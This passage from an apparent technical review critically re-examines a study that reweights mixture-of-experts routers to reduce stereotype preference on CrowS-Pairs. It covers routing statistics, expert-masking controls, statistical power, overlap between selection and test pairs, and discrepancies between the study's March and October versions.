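Even if the group's meaning caused the whole difference in routing, the difference would be weak evidence of a stereotype. Router logits are z = Wh, where h is the token's vector, so the logits for two tokens differ by W(h₁ − h₂), and routing can change only if h changes. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) found in five models that tokens with similar vectors reliably get similar logits. They conclude that expert specialisation comes from how a model represents text, and that the router adds little of its own. Any competent MoE model has to represent "the female doctor" differently from "the doctor", so we should expect some change in routing whether or not the model has learned stereotypes.

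The same study gives a reason to doubt that routing on a prompt predicts routing during generation. In the model Ling-mini, pairs of related questions led to almost identical expert use while the model processed the prompt. Once it began to write, some pairs stayed similar and others diverged sharply, and the prompt's routing did not indicate which pairs would diverge. A profile built from prompts may therefore work better for CrowS-Pairs, where the model scores finished sentences, than for text the model writes itself.

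An expert that responds to "female" probably also handles several unrelated kinds of input. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal vectors into more recognisable features, to find the 20 features that best predict each expert's selection, and then grouped those features by meaning. Each expert's features fell into 10.8 groups on average in OLMoE's last layer and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. The figure was about 16.6 for features assigned at random, so the experts are somewhat specialised, but the features of an expert with a single speciality would all fall into one group.

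Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, argue that single experts are the wrong thing to study. They recorded each token's top-ranked expert in consecutive layers and found that tokens with the same sequence of experts, or path, tend to have related functions, even across languages. In gpt-oss-20b, "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning followed the same path. If demographic associations depend on paths, a score for one expert in one layer will capture them poorly.

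However, some evidence suggests that the experts a model selects for a topic push its output towards that topic. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, identified the expert in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B that most often ranked first for a set of Chinese religious words. They then gave the model 60 neutral English prompts and added 8 to that expert's logit in each of 16 middle layers. English religious words became 7.1 times as likely as when randomly chosen experts received the same boost. Because the Chinese and English words share no tokens, these experts must do more than detect particular words.

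Even after the boost, the probability of a religious word stayed below 1%, and the model's text hardly changed. Of nine topics, only religion and money responded strongly. The boost raised the chosen expert's weight to about 96%, whereas an expert that ranks first naturally typically has a weight of 42%. At that weight, the effect was smaller but still present.

Promoting an expert is also the opposite of what FARE does, which is to penalize experts. Athmaram and colleagues removed, in one layer, a religion expert that the model had selected without intervention. This did not reliably make religious words less likely than removing a comparable expert did. Other experts may have made up for the loss. A model can sometimes produce an association without an expert that is able to produce it, and penalizing an expert reduces a stereotype only if the model depends on that expert to produce it.

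Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, distinguish domain experts, which the router favours for a subject, from driver experts, which change the model's predictions when their router scores are disturbed. Turning down the driver experts for mathematics cut DeepSeekMoE's accuracy from 84.6% to 75.8%, while turning down the domain experts cut it only to 81.3%. On a general-knowledge test, turning down the domain experts did more damage. These figures need some caution because, in each of the three models, the reported mathematics gains from turning up domain experts and driver experts are identical to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error. FARE's φ resembles the measure for domain experts because it depends only on selection. The lists that Fayyaz and colleagues use in SteerMoE are more closely tied to the behaviour they target, because they come from prompts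 that contrast that behaviour directly.

### Do routing statistics predict what removing an expert does?

Developers who want a smaller MoE model often delete the experts that look least important in routing records. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, June 2026) tests whether such records predict how removing an expert affects a particular token.

It covers OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a later DeepSeek model, and four statistics: how often the router selects an expert, the average weight it gives the expert when it does, the size of the expert's output, and how much that output varies. For each statistic, in five layers of each model, the test went as follows:

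1. Take 200 token positions from Wikipedia text.
2. At each position, rank the selected experts by the statistic.
3. Replace the output of the highest-ranked expert with zero and record how much worse the model predicts the next token.
4. Restore that expert and do the same with the lowest-ranked one.
5. Check whether removing the highest-ranked expert does reliably more harm.

This gives 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model. The statistic was not significant in any of them after the study corrected for the number of comparisons. The effects were also small, with Cohen's d (the average difference divided by its standard deviation) below 0.23 in every combination.

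The only significant effect came from a control, in which Engmann and colleagues ranked the experts by the weight the router gave them on the token in question rather than by an average over many texts. In OLMoE's last layer, removing the highest-weighted expert did more harm than removing the lowest-weighted one (d = 0.231, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.37, p = 0.0013). They take this as a sign that the test could have detected a real effect in any of the four main statistics.

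That argument is weaker than it looks. For the main statistics, the study also requires a significant result on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is less sensitive to a few extreme values. It dismisses an effect close in size to the control's, in Qwen1.5-MoE's last layer, because it fails that test (d = 0.222, Wilcoxon p = 0.036). The control also fails it, with p = 0.019 against a corrected threshold of 0.01. I think it is safer to conclude that routing statistics predict an expert's importance weakly at best than to conclude that the study has shown they predict nothing.

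A second experiment on OLMoE removed seven of the eight selected experts at a single position. In layer 8, the only layer that Lee and colleagues adjust in this model, this raised the average prediction error by 0.070, equivalent to a fall of about 7% in the probability of the right token. In the last layer it raised the error by 0.431, mostly because of a minority of tokens. If the model can do without nearly all of its selected experts in layer 8, changing which ones it uses there may have little effect on anything, including stereotypes. FARE, however, acts on every token and replaces the experts it drops.

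The audit found little support for inferring what an expert contributes from how often a router selects it. φ relies on the same inference, but the audit doesn't test φ directly, because none of its four statistics measures a response to demographic words and its outcome is the prediction of Wikipedia text.

### The "standing committee"

Routing is also less evenly spread than the number of experts suggests. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, into nine domains such as physics, law and the humanities. They looked for experts that ranked near the top in more than 80% of the domains and kept those with the best combination of high and stable ranks. They call this group a standing committee.

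In the layers the study reports in detail, the committee has two to five experts. They hold 61% to 71% of the routing weight in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 51% to 67% in Qwen3, but only 30% to 44% in OLMoE. The router sends them words such as "the", "in" and "which", and sends technical terms to a changing set of other experts. The figures may overstate how similar the domains are, because the study by default records routing only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions often end the same way.

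When Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12% for an early layer, 9% for a middle layer and 3% for a late layer. The model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. The researchers did not suppress an equal number of other experts for comparison, so some of the damage could have occurred whichever experts they suppressed.

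If the experts with high φ are committee members, FARE's penalties put the model's general language ability at risk. Otherwise, the penalties may change little, because they act on experts that carry a small part of the routing weight. Neither study checks whether the two groups overlap, but it is plausible that they do, because the largest term in φ favours experts that the router already selects often.

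## The main experiment: reweighting in five models

The October version of the FARE study tests whether turning down the experts that respond most to demographic words reduces a model's stereotyping. For each of the five models, Lee and colleagues built the sensitivity profile φ, chose the layers in which to apply it and a penalty strength λ, and scored all 1,508 CrowS-Pairs pairs with and without the penalty. Stereotype preference fell by 0.5 to 1.3 points in four models. In the fifth, DeepSeekMoE, the selection procedure resulted in no intervention.

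These are small changes. OLMoE starts at 0.684, so it would have to fall by 18.4 points to reach parity, and it fell by 0.6. After correction for the number of tests, none of the four falls is statistically significant. (In March, Lee and Choi had reported a fall of 4.4 points in OLMoE.)

### Choosing the layers

Lee and colleagues choose layers by trial. They apply the penalty in one layer at a time and measure two things: stereotype preference on 300 sentence pairs drawn from CrowS-Pairs, and perplexity on 200 prompts. Each layer then gets a score for how much stereotype reduction it gives per unit of perplexity. In the notation of the March version, the score for layer l is

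R(l) = (fall in stereotype preference) / (|change in perplexity| + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

A ratio like this can favour a layer where the penalty has almost no effect. Suppose the penalty moves a net 2 of the 300 pairs away from the stereotype in one layer and raises perplexity by 0.01, while in another layer it moves a net 7 pairs and raises perplexity by 0.1. The ratios are 0.67 and 0.23, so the first layer ranks higher, even though a net change of 2 pairs in 300 could easily be chance.

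The trials themselves are informative. In most layers, penalising the demographically sensitive experts moved the model further from parity:

| Model | Layers tried | Layers in which the penalty increased the distance from parity |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 16 | 10 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 27 | 16 |
| Mixtral | 32 | 18 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 24 | 21 |
| Qwen3 | 48 | 31 |

That is 96 of 147 layers. If high-φ experts were a main source of stereotypes, we would expect the opposite pattern. But this doesn't show that the penalty makes models more stereotyped, because all the layers of a model share the same 300 pairs. Some of those pairs are nearly tied, and almost any disturbance can tip them. If more of the near-ties happen to lean anti-stereotypical, disturbing any layer will tend to raise stereotype preference. The changes were also small, at most 11 of the 300 pairs in Qwen3 and 7 in the other models.

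### Choosing the strength

With the layers fixed, Lee and colleagues try a grid of strengths from 0 to 3. They keep the one that brings stereotype preference on the 300 pairs closest to 0.5, provided that perplexity stays within the budget:

λ* = the λ that minimises |preference(λ) − 0.5|, subject to perplexity(λ) ≤ (1 + β) × perplexity(0),

where β is the perplexity budget. Every strength on the grid stayed within the budget, so the budget excluded nothing and the 300 pairs decided the matter alone.

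Three hundred pairs is a small sample for this purpose. Each pair counts as 0 or 1, so the standard error of the preference (roughly, how far it would typically shift if we drew a different 300 pairs) is √(p(1 − p)/300). This is at most √(0.25/300) = 0.029, or 2.9 points, when p = 0.5, and 2.7 points for a model at 0.68. From no penalty to the strongest, the distance from parity varied by at most 9 pairs, or 3 points. The best and worst strengths therefore differ by about one standard error, and those close to the best differ from it by less.

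This comparison somewhat overstates the noise. Every strength is scored on the same pairs, so an unusually stereotyped draw affects them all alike, and the difference between two strengths is more precise than either figure. The noise in that difference depends on how many pairs change sides. In the final results, 2.5% to 6.4% of pairs changed sides, depending on the model, which would be about 8 to 19 pairs in a sample of 300. If each were equally likely to move either way, the net change would have a standard error of about 3 to 4 pairs, or 0.9 to 1.5 points. A spread of 9 pairs between the extremes of a grid is somewhat larger than the noise in a single comparison, but the procedure tries many strengths and keeps the best. Lee and colleagues describe each chosen λ as a near-tie.

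Sharma and colleagues had the same difficulty when they masked experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They tried many masking schemes on 300 code-translation prompts, and the five best preserved between 249 and 255 of the model's outputs. They then ran three of the leading schemes on 500 new prompts. The first-round winner, which they would have recommended had they stopped there, came last with 408 outputs preserved. A scheme that had preserved 250 in the first round came first with 419, while masking little more than half as many experts.

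In DeepSeekMoE, the best penalty strength was zero. According to the March version, this model has a stereotype preference of only 0.537 before any intervention, so it had little bias to reduce, and a few pairs moving the wrong way would be enough to make no penalty look best. This differs from a penalty that was applied and failed.

The composition of φ mattered about as little as its strength. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the profile from the activation rate difference alone, from pointwise mutual information alone, and from both together, and also tested an empty profile that leaves the model unchanged. Across these versions, the distance from parity on the 300 pairs varied by at most 10 pairs in the four models with a nonzero λ, and the ranking of the versions differed from model to model. No obvious reweighting of the same measurements would therefore have improved the weak results much.

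### Results on the full benchmark

The table gives stereotype preference on all 1,508 pairs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The p-values come from a paired permutation test, which estimates how often a change at least this large would occur if the penalty were equally likely to push a pair in either direction.

| Model | Without penalty | With penalty | Change (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
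| OLMoE | 0.684 (0.660 to 0.709) | 0.678 (0.654 to 0.704) | −0.6 | 0.343 |
| Mixtral | 0.670 (0.645 to 0.694) | 0.665 (0.639 to 0.688) | −0.5 | 0.327 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.656 (0.632 to 0.680) | 0.644 (0.619 to 0.668) | −1.3 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3 | 0.605 (0.579 to 0.631) | 0.597 (0.573 to 0.622) | −0.8 | 0.267 |
| DeepSeekMoE | no intervention selected | | | |

Only Qwen1.5-MoE has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and correcting for multiple tests raises it from 0.015 to 0.235. The correction is needed because four models on four benchmarks already give 16 comparisons. If the penalty had no effect in any of them, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.015 or lower would be about one in five.

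Lee and colleagues compared the selected experts with and without the penalty to check whether the changes were so small because the routing had stayed the same, either through a bug or because the penalty was too weak to change any selection. The selection changed for 99.7% of tokens in OLMoE and for 17.3% in Mixtral.

In OLMoE, nearly every token went through a different set of experts in layer 8, the only layer the penalty acts on, yet stereotype preference hardly changed. This fits the finding of Engmann and colleagues that the model can do without most of its selected experts in that layer. The Mixtral result is weaker evidence, because more than four fifths of tokens kept their original experts. The penalty could still change how much weight each of the two selected experts received, but this setting does not test what happens when most of Mixtral's tokens go to different experts.

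### Pairs that change sides

The penalty switched more pairs than the average suggests, because switches in opposite directions cancel. In OLMoE, 40 pairs went from stereotypical to anti-stereotypical, 31 went the other way, and the other 1,437 stayed on the same side. The net change of 9 pairs out of 1,508 is the reported fall of 0.6%.

We can check the p-value by treating the 71 pairs that moved as fair coin tosses. The difference between heads and tails in 71 tosses has a standard deviation of √71, or about 8.4. A difference of 9 is barely more than one standard deviation, and a difference at least that large occurs about a third of the time. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the 55 pairs that moved split 37 to 18, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time.

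| Model | Away from the stereotype | Towards it | Net | Share of pairs that moved | Approximate 95% interval for the change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 40 | 31 | 9 | 4.7% | −1.7 to +0.5 |
| Mixtral | 22 | 15 | 7 | 2.5% | −1.3 to +0.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 37 | 18 | 19 | 3.6% | −2.2 to −0.3 |
| Qwen3 | 54 | 42 | 12 | 6.4% | −2.1 to +0.5 |

The intervals in the last column are calculated from the counts using the same coin-toss reasoning, without correcting for multiple tests. They are much narrower than the intervals in the previous table suggest. OLMoE's preference is uncertain by about 2.4 points in either direction, but the change in its preference is uncertain by only 1.1 points. The change depends only on the 71 pairs that moved, so uncertainty about the other 1,437 doesn't affect it.

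Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends paired comparisons for this reason. If A and B are a model's scores on the same item under two conditions, then

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

The more alike the two conditions are, the larger the covariance and the smaller the noise in the difference between them. A model with a light penalty in one layer is very similar to the same model without it. So the study can detect fairly small effects, which makes its failure to find a large one more convincing.

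A model gives the same sentence the same probability every time, so its CrowS-Pairs score doesn't vary between runs. The score is still uncertain, because the 1,508 pairs are only a sample of the stereotypes that people could have written down. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Even if both would repeat every answer, the second is not reliably better, because another 100 questions of the same kind could easily reverse the order.

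### Where the average misleads

Stereotype preference rose in some demographic categories even though it fell overall. A developer who looked only at the average could ship a model that had become slightly more stereotyped about some groups. However, a few pairs can produce such a reversal in a small category. CrowS-Pairs has 516 pairs about race but only 60 about disability. At OLMoE's rate, the model's preference would switch in about three of those 60 pairs, and if two of the three switched towards the stereotype, stereotype preference in the category would rise by 1.7 points. It would take a much larger test to tell whether the penalty harms a particular group.

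There is also reason to expect uneven effects, because φ comes only from prompts about gender, race, religion and nationality. Any change on pairs about age, disability or social class is a side effect.

Adding a word changes a sentence's average probability per token for reasons unrelated to stereotypes, so Lee and colleagues looked separately at the 966 pairs in which both sentences have the same number of tokens in OLMoE's vocabulary. Preference on these pairs fell from 0.715 to 0.700, a net change of 15 pairs. The net fall over the full set was only 9 pairs, so preference on the remaining 542 must have risen by a net 6 pairs, or 1.1 points.

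This could be a real effect that unequal sentence lengths partly conceal. The equal-length pairs are the cleaner comparison, and they show a fall of 1.6 points, nearly three times the headline figure. But this is one breakdown among several, and nobody has explained why length should reverse the sign. If 4.7% of the 966 pairs changed sides, as in the full set, a net change of 15 pairs would be a little over two standard deviations. That would justify a test on new pairs, but it is too little to support a claim. Even after the larger fall, the subset is at 0.700, further from parity than the full set was before the intervention.

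The penalty did not have larger effects on BBQ either. Accuracy on the disambiguated questions changed by at most 1.4 points, so the models largely kept their reading comprehension.

### Controls

Any change to the router alters the model's probabilities and will reverse its preference in some near-tied pairs. Stereotype preference could therefore fall after penalising high-φ experts even if φ had not found the right experts. Lee and colleagues ran several controls to test for this.

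The first control replaces the penalty with random noise in the routing. They adjusted the amount of noise by repeated halving until it raised perplexity about as much as FARE did. The search stopped once the noise came within 10% of FARE's change in perplexity, or kept the closest of 12 attempts if none did. The resulting perplexities differed from FARE's by no more than about 0.1 in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3, but by up to 0.8 in Mixtral. If noise that raises perplexity as much as FARE also changes preference as much as φ does, the change comes from disturbing the model and φ adds nothing. The control can show only that the two interventions raise perplexity about equally on one set of prompts, and they may still disturb the model in different ways.

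Two other controls keep the penalty but choose the experts differently. One draws eight experts at random from all the MoE layers, to test whether the choice of experts matters. The other selects experts that stand out consistently, following SAFEx, a method that other researchers developed to find experts linked to safety behaviour. Lee and colleagues drew ten random subsets, each containing 80% of the profiling data, and ranked the experts in each by activation rate difference. They kept the experts that ranked in the top eight in more than half of the subsets, which left seven or eight per model. This guards against the possibility that φ failed because it picked up quirks of particular prompts. It doesn't address the more basic concern that an expert may respond very consistently to a demographic word and still have nothing to do with the stereotype.

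Other controls change the profile itself. A random profile, which assigns penalties without regard to demographic words, tests whether the pattern in φ matters, but Lee and colleagues generated only one, and another could have behaved differently. Truncated profiles keep the penalty only for the highest-scoring experts, to test whether penalizing a few experts could have the same effect as penalizing the full list. In OLMoE and Qwen3, none of the experts in the five-expert profile was in a layer that the procedure had selected, so the models ran exactly as before. The five-expert result therefore doesn't show whether penalizing a few experts would be enough in these two models.

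The size of FARE's effect limits all of these comparisons. Each change has a standard error of about half a point, so the difference between FARE and a control typically has a standard error of more than half a point. FARE moved three of the models by less than a point. For those models, we could conclude that φ did better than a control only if the control clearly moved preference in the opposite direction.

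### Removing experts altogether

The profile controls do not rule out that the penalties were too mild or fell in the wrong layers. Hard masks test both possibilities because they exclude experts completely and can be applied in any layer. In each of the five models, including DeepSeekMoE, Lee and colleagues masked the 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 experts with the highest φ across all layers, the 10, 20 and 30 with the lowest, and random sets of 10 and 20, with three draws of each size. They also masked the ten highest-scoring experts within the selected layers.

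| Model | Largest change in stereotype preference under any mask (points, either direction) | 30 experts as a share of all routed experts |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 1.0 | 2.9% |
| DeepSeekMoE | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| Mixtral | 1.3 | 11.7% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 1.0 | 2.1% |
| Qwen3 | 1.0 | 0.5% |

These are the largest of 15 results per model, so some would exceed the typical change even if masking had no systematic effect. Accuracy on the 817 TruthfulQA questions also changed by at most 1.5 points. The masking results make it unlikely that a small group of high-φ experts holds most of a model's stereotypes, because removing such a group would have changed preference far more.

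The masking results don't rule out that the stereotypes are located in experts but spread over hundreds of them. Thirty is more than a tenth of Mixtral's experts but only one in 200 of Qwen3's. Masking the lowest-scoring experts is also less informative than it seems, because in DeepSeekMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3 so many experts are tied for the lowest φ that the choice among them is arbitrary.

Stereotype preference on CrowS-Pairs can change in these models. When Lee and colleagues put a short instruction to respond without bias in front of each sentence, preference moved by up to 3.4 points, more than twice as much as with the routing penalty or any of the masks. The change was in the wrong direction, towards the stereotype, but the benchmark is sensitive enough to detect an intervention that affects the model's probabilities more strongly.

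### The selection pairs are also test pairs

The most serious flaw in the design is that the 300 pairs used to choose the layers and the strength are also among the 1,508 pairs used to measure the result. The setting that does best on those 300 pairs may do so partly by chance, and the final score includes the same chance gains. This makes a fall in measured bias more likely to appear even if the penalty does nothing.

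On the 300 selection pairs, the distance from parity varied by at most 9 pairs over the grid, which includes λ = 0, so the chosen strength can't have improved on the unpenalised model by more than 9 pairs there. OLMoE's total gain was 9 pairs and Mixtral's was 7, so the selection pairs could account for both gains entirely. In Qwen1.5-MoE, at least 10 of the net gain of 19 pairs must come from the 1,208 pairs not used for selection. If those pairs changed sides at the same rate as the rest, about 44 of them did, and a net 10 out of 44 is only 1.5 standard deviations.

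All four models moved in the same direction, with a total of 153 pairs moving away from the stereotype and 106 towards it. For 259 independent coin tosses, a difference of 47 would be nearly three standard deviations. But the four models were tested on the same sentences, so their results aren't independent, and the selection could account for up to 9 pairs in each model, or 36 of the 47. On the unused pairs, the remaining average fall is between 0.2 and 1.0 points. A real effect of that size is possible, but it would be of little practical use.

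*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) shows how to avoid the problem. Raj steered four dense models by adding a vector to their internal state to strengthen or weaken behaviours such as flattery and refusal. He chose the layer and strength on one set of examples, fixed them, and then measured the effect on a separate set. The average effect was 12.5 points on the first set and 12.4 on the second, so almost none of it was due to luck in choosing the settings.

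The same experiment shows that an intervention can meet a tight limit on accuracy loss on the data used to choose it, then exceed that limit on new data. Raj allowed each intervention to lower accuracy on three general benchmarks by no more than a set amount, with a margin for statistical error. Under the strictest limit, one percentage point, 24 interventions qualified on the first set of questions. On new questions, only 9 of them both kept their effect and stayed within the limit, and nearly all of the other 15 exceeded the accuracy limit.

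Raj compared each of 109 interventions with 20 random vectors of the same length, 20 vectors made by shuffling the labels of the training examples, and further random vectors that disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts to the same degree. The random vectors had an average effect close to zero, while the learned ones averaged 12.4 points. The last of these controls serves the same purpose as the noise that Lee and colleagues matched on perplexity. It can show that the learned direction matters when the effect is as large as Raj's, but it can't show much either way when the change is less than a point.

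### How large an effect could remain

The study found no significant fall, but this doesn't prove that the penalty does nothing. To show that, researchers decide in advance what size of effect would be too small to matter, then test whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such equivalence tests to detect changes in a model's behaviour. It also measures the test's results when nothing has changed, by comparing two samples from the same model. Lee and colleagues set no such limit beforehand, so they can't claim to have shown that the penalised and unpenalised models are equivalent.

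For the settings tested, the intervals are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 2.2 points in any of the four models. A fall of that size would take Qwen1.5-MoE about a seventh of the way to parity. The limit for OLMoE is 1.7 points, which would take it less than a tenth of the way. Before correction, a true change of 1.1 to 1.8 points, depending on the model, would have produced a significant result about 80% of the time. Effects of about half a point remain possible in every model, and in three of them the effect could be in either direction.

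These limits apply to the settings the procedure chose, each of which was run only once. Scoring is deterministic, so repeating it would add nothing, but repeating the selection might. Lee and colleagues drew three different sets of 300 pairs for the selection, and the results above come from the first. With strengths this close to a tie, another set could lead to a different λ or different layers. In a separate sweep of λ up to 6 on the full benchmark, no model's preference moved by more than 1.3 points, so they are unlikely to have missed a much better strength for the layers they used. The sweep doesn't cover other layers or combinations of layers.

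Every profile in the study also applied the same penalties to every token. A penalty that applied only when a sentence mentioned a group, or that used a separate profile for each group, could be much stronger where it applied without disturbing other text. The experiment did not test either option, or a profile that identified experts by their effect on the model's output for stereotyped sentences instead of by how often the router selects them.

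## How the study's first version differs, and what could explain it

The first version, from March, had a positive result. Lee and Choi reported that their penalty lowered OLMoE's stereotype preference by 4.4 points, seven times as much as in the October version, but also lowered the model's TruthfulQA accuracy by 6.3 points. DeepSeekMoE seemed to become less stereotyped and more accurate, but neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests. The other three models hardly changed.

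| Model | Layers adjusted | λ | Stereotype preference | p | TruthfulQA accuracy | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 5, 6, 11 | 1.00 | 0.679 → 0.635 | 0.0001 | 25.0% → 18.7% | 0.002 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 1 | 3.00 | 0.537 → 0.517 | 0.034 | 22.3% → 26.3% | 0.030 |
| Mixtral | 9, 13, 31 | 0.75 | 0.669 → 0.666 | 0.593 | 33.7% → 34.0% | 1.00 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 6 | 0.10 | 0.656 → 0.655 | 1.00 | 30.7% → 32.0% | 0.546 |
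| Qwen3 | 12, 24, 36 | 1.50 | 0.601 → 0.601 | 1.00 | 33.0% → 32.3% | 0.792 |

In OLMoE, the changes amount to a net 66 of 1,508 sentence pairs and 19 of 300 questions. Lee and Choi interpret them as a trade-off. In their view, the experts that carry stereotypes also carry general knowledge, so a developer cannot reduce the stereotypes without losing some of the knowledge. The October version reports neither the large fall nor the trade-off.

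### The two versions side by side

| | March version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Subtracts λφ from the router logits | Multiplies the probabilities by max(1 − λφ, 0) |
| Highest possible φ | 1.8 | 1 |
| Layers adjusted in OLMoE | 5, 6 and 11 | 8 |
| λ | 1 for OLMoE, 0.1 to 3 for the others | Chosen from 0 to 3; zero for DeepSeekMoE |
| Perplexity budget | 100% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA questions | 300 | 817, or 300 in some comparisons |
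| OLMoE's stereotype preference before any penalty | 0.679 | 0.684 |
| Change in OLMoE's stereotype preference | −4.4 points | −0.6 points |
| Change in OLMoE's TruthfulQA accuracy under hard masking | −6.3 points for the ten most sensitive experts, −0.3 for the ten least sensitive | At most 1.5 points in either direction under any mask |
| Description of the test data | Held-out test splits | Selection and evaluation items overlap |

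The revised paper does not isolate a cause for the change. Lee and colleagues vary the strength, the profile and the masked experts within the October set-up, but they do not rerun the March set-up in any of these checks. Their figures still make some of the simpler explanations unlikely.

The tighter perplexity budget did not force the procedure to choose a milder penalty, because every strength on the October grid stayed within it. The new budget would, however, have ruled out the March setting for OLMoE, which raised perplexity to 1.96 times its baseline.

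The larger set of TruthfulQA questions is not enough to explain the difference either. In October, Lee and colleagues still used 300 questions to compare profiles, and accuracy changed by −1.7 to +1.0 points. For the hard masks, if the March loss of 19 questions had recurred among the first 300, the other 517 would have needed a net gain of about seven to keep the overall change within 1.5 points, which is possible but unlikely.

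The new description of the data doesn't explain much either. The March version described its test splits as held-out, but it scored all 1,508 CrowS-Pairs pairs, including those used to choose the settings. The October version has the same overlap but discloses it. A lucky choice of settings could have inflated the March result by some pairs, but in October the best and worst strengths differed by only 9 of the 300 pairs used for selection, far fewer than 66.

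The new penalty formula and the choice of layers are more plausible explanations. It is hard to say which version's penalty is stronger. The March formula left every expert with at least 17% of its original probability before rescaling, while the October formula removed seven experts from OLMoE's layer 8 entirely. But the March penalty acted in three layers, so its effects could build up from one to the next.

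However, the formula cannot explain the change in the masking results, because hard masking excludes an expert regardless of the rule used for the soft penalty. If the same experts were masked in the same model, something else must have changed.

The scores also differed before any intervention. OLMoE's stereotype preference without a penalty was 0.679 in March and 0.684 in October, a difference of about seven pairs. Qwen3's differed by about six. Scoring without a penalty is deterministic, so the scoring code, the numerical precision, the software or the release of the model must have differed. A difference of seven pairs is small compared with 66 pairs, but its cause could have a larger effect once the router's scores are changed.

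A direct test would run the March formula on layers 5, 6 and 11 with the October code, then change one setting at a time.

### Random and inverted profiles did better than the targeted one

The March version already contained reasons to doubt that φ had found the experts responsible for stereotypes. Lee and Choi replaced OLMoE's standard profile with several artificial ones, keeping λ at 1:

| Profile | Change in stereotype preference (points) | Change in TruthfulQA accuracy (points) |
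|---|---|---|
| Standard φ | −4.4 | −6.3 |
| Random, average of five | −5.3 | −2.7 |
| Inverted | −6.7 | −1.3 |
| Flat | −2.9 | −3.3 |
| Five highest-scoring experts only | −0.3 | −3.0 |
| Ten highest-scoring experts only | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Hundred highest-scoring experts only | −5.0 | −4.3 |

Random penalties lowered stereotype preference more than the targeted ones did, and they reduced accuracy less than half as much. The inverted profile did better still on both measures.

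The inverted profile gives each expert a score of φ_max − φ, so the experts that respond most to demographic words receive the smallest penalty. Under the March formula, its effect is easy to work out:

z − λ(φ_max − φ) = z + λφ − λφ_max.

The last term is the same for every expert, so it cancels. This leaves z + λφ, the opposite of the standard penalty. Turning the sensitive experts up lowered stereotype preference by 6.7 points, and turning them down by the same amount lowered it by 4.4. If these experts were causing the stereotypes, at least one of those changes should have raised stereotype preference.

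Changing the shape of the profile made little difference. Lee and Choi raised the scores to powers from 0.25 to 4. Lower powers make the penalties more even, and higher powers concentrate them on the highest-scoring experts. Stereotype preference fell by 4.3 to 5.4 points each time.

They acknowledged that random penalties worked better on OLMoE. They interpreted this to mean that FARE can reveal whether a model's stereotype preference responds to routing at all, even if it doesn't find the best way to change it. They also pointed to DeepSeekMoE, where the standard profile lowered the preference by 2.1 points and a random one by only 0.5. But the drop in DeepSeekMoE was not statistically significant after correction, and the October procedure selected no intervention for that model, so this is weak support for φ.

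A simpler explanation of the OLMoE results is that almost any large enough disturbance lowered the model's stereotype preference. A badly damaged model becomes worse at distinguishing the more natural sentence, and its score drifts towards 0.5. But damage alone does not always have this effect. In October, one random mask raised OLMoE's perplexity by 38% without changing its stereotype preference.

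### The flat profile should have done nothing

The flat profile is a more basic problem. Its equal penalties should cancel and leave the scores unchanged, but stereotype preference fell by 2.9 points (about 44 pairs) and TruthfulQA accuracy fell by 3.3 points (ten questions). Neither version of the paper mentions this conflict, which is inferred from comparing the March formula with the March results. Either the code did not follow the formula, or the two scores being compared came from different conditions.

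Rounding could reorder experts whose scores are almost tied, but it is unlikely to move a net 44 pairs in the same direction. A more plausible explanation is that the code also changed the weights of the selected experts, though nobody has tested this on FARE. If the code rescaled the weights to sum to one, which OLMoE normally does not do, the layer's output would grow under any profile, including a flat one.

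Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, found that rescaling the weights in every layer of OLMoE greatly increased its perplexity. With four experts selected for each token, perplexity rose from 15.28 to 27,852. With 16, it rose from 10.75 to 88.76. They did not report a rescaled result for the usual eight.

These figures allow a rough check if each of OLMoE's 16 layers is assumed to contribute equally. Rescaling would then multiply perplexity by about 1.6 per layer with four experts and 1.14 with 16 experts, or by about 4.1 and 1.5 over three layers. The March figure of 1.96 falls between those totals, but the match is only suggestive because the range is wide and the layers may not contribute equally.

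The pattern across models partly fits the supposed error. Mixtral and Qwen3 already rescale their weights, so the error would not affect them, and neither model changed in March. But Qwen1.5-MoE does not rescale its weights, and it didn't change either. The result for the five-expert profile also fits poorly. This profile moved OLMoE's preference by only 0.3 points, but rescaling in the same layers should have moved it about as much as the flat profile did.

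That five-expert profile still lowered the TruthfulQA score by 3.0 points, and the ten-expert, random and flat profiles lowered it by about the same amount. Such similar losses under such different penalties, one of which should do nothing, suggest that part of the loss came from something the runs had in common. For instance, Lee and Choi might have measured the baseline with slightly different code. The inverted profile's smaller loss doesn't fit this explanation well, so it remains a guess too. Without knowing the cause, it is impossible to say how much of the 4.4-point fall in stereotype preference came from the penalty.

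### Are bias and knowledge entangled?

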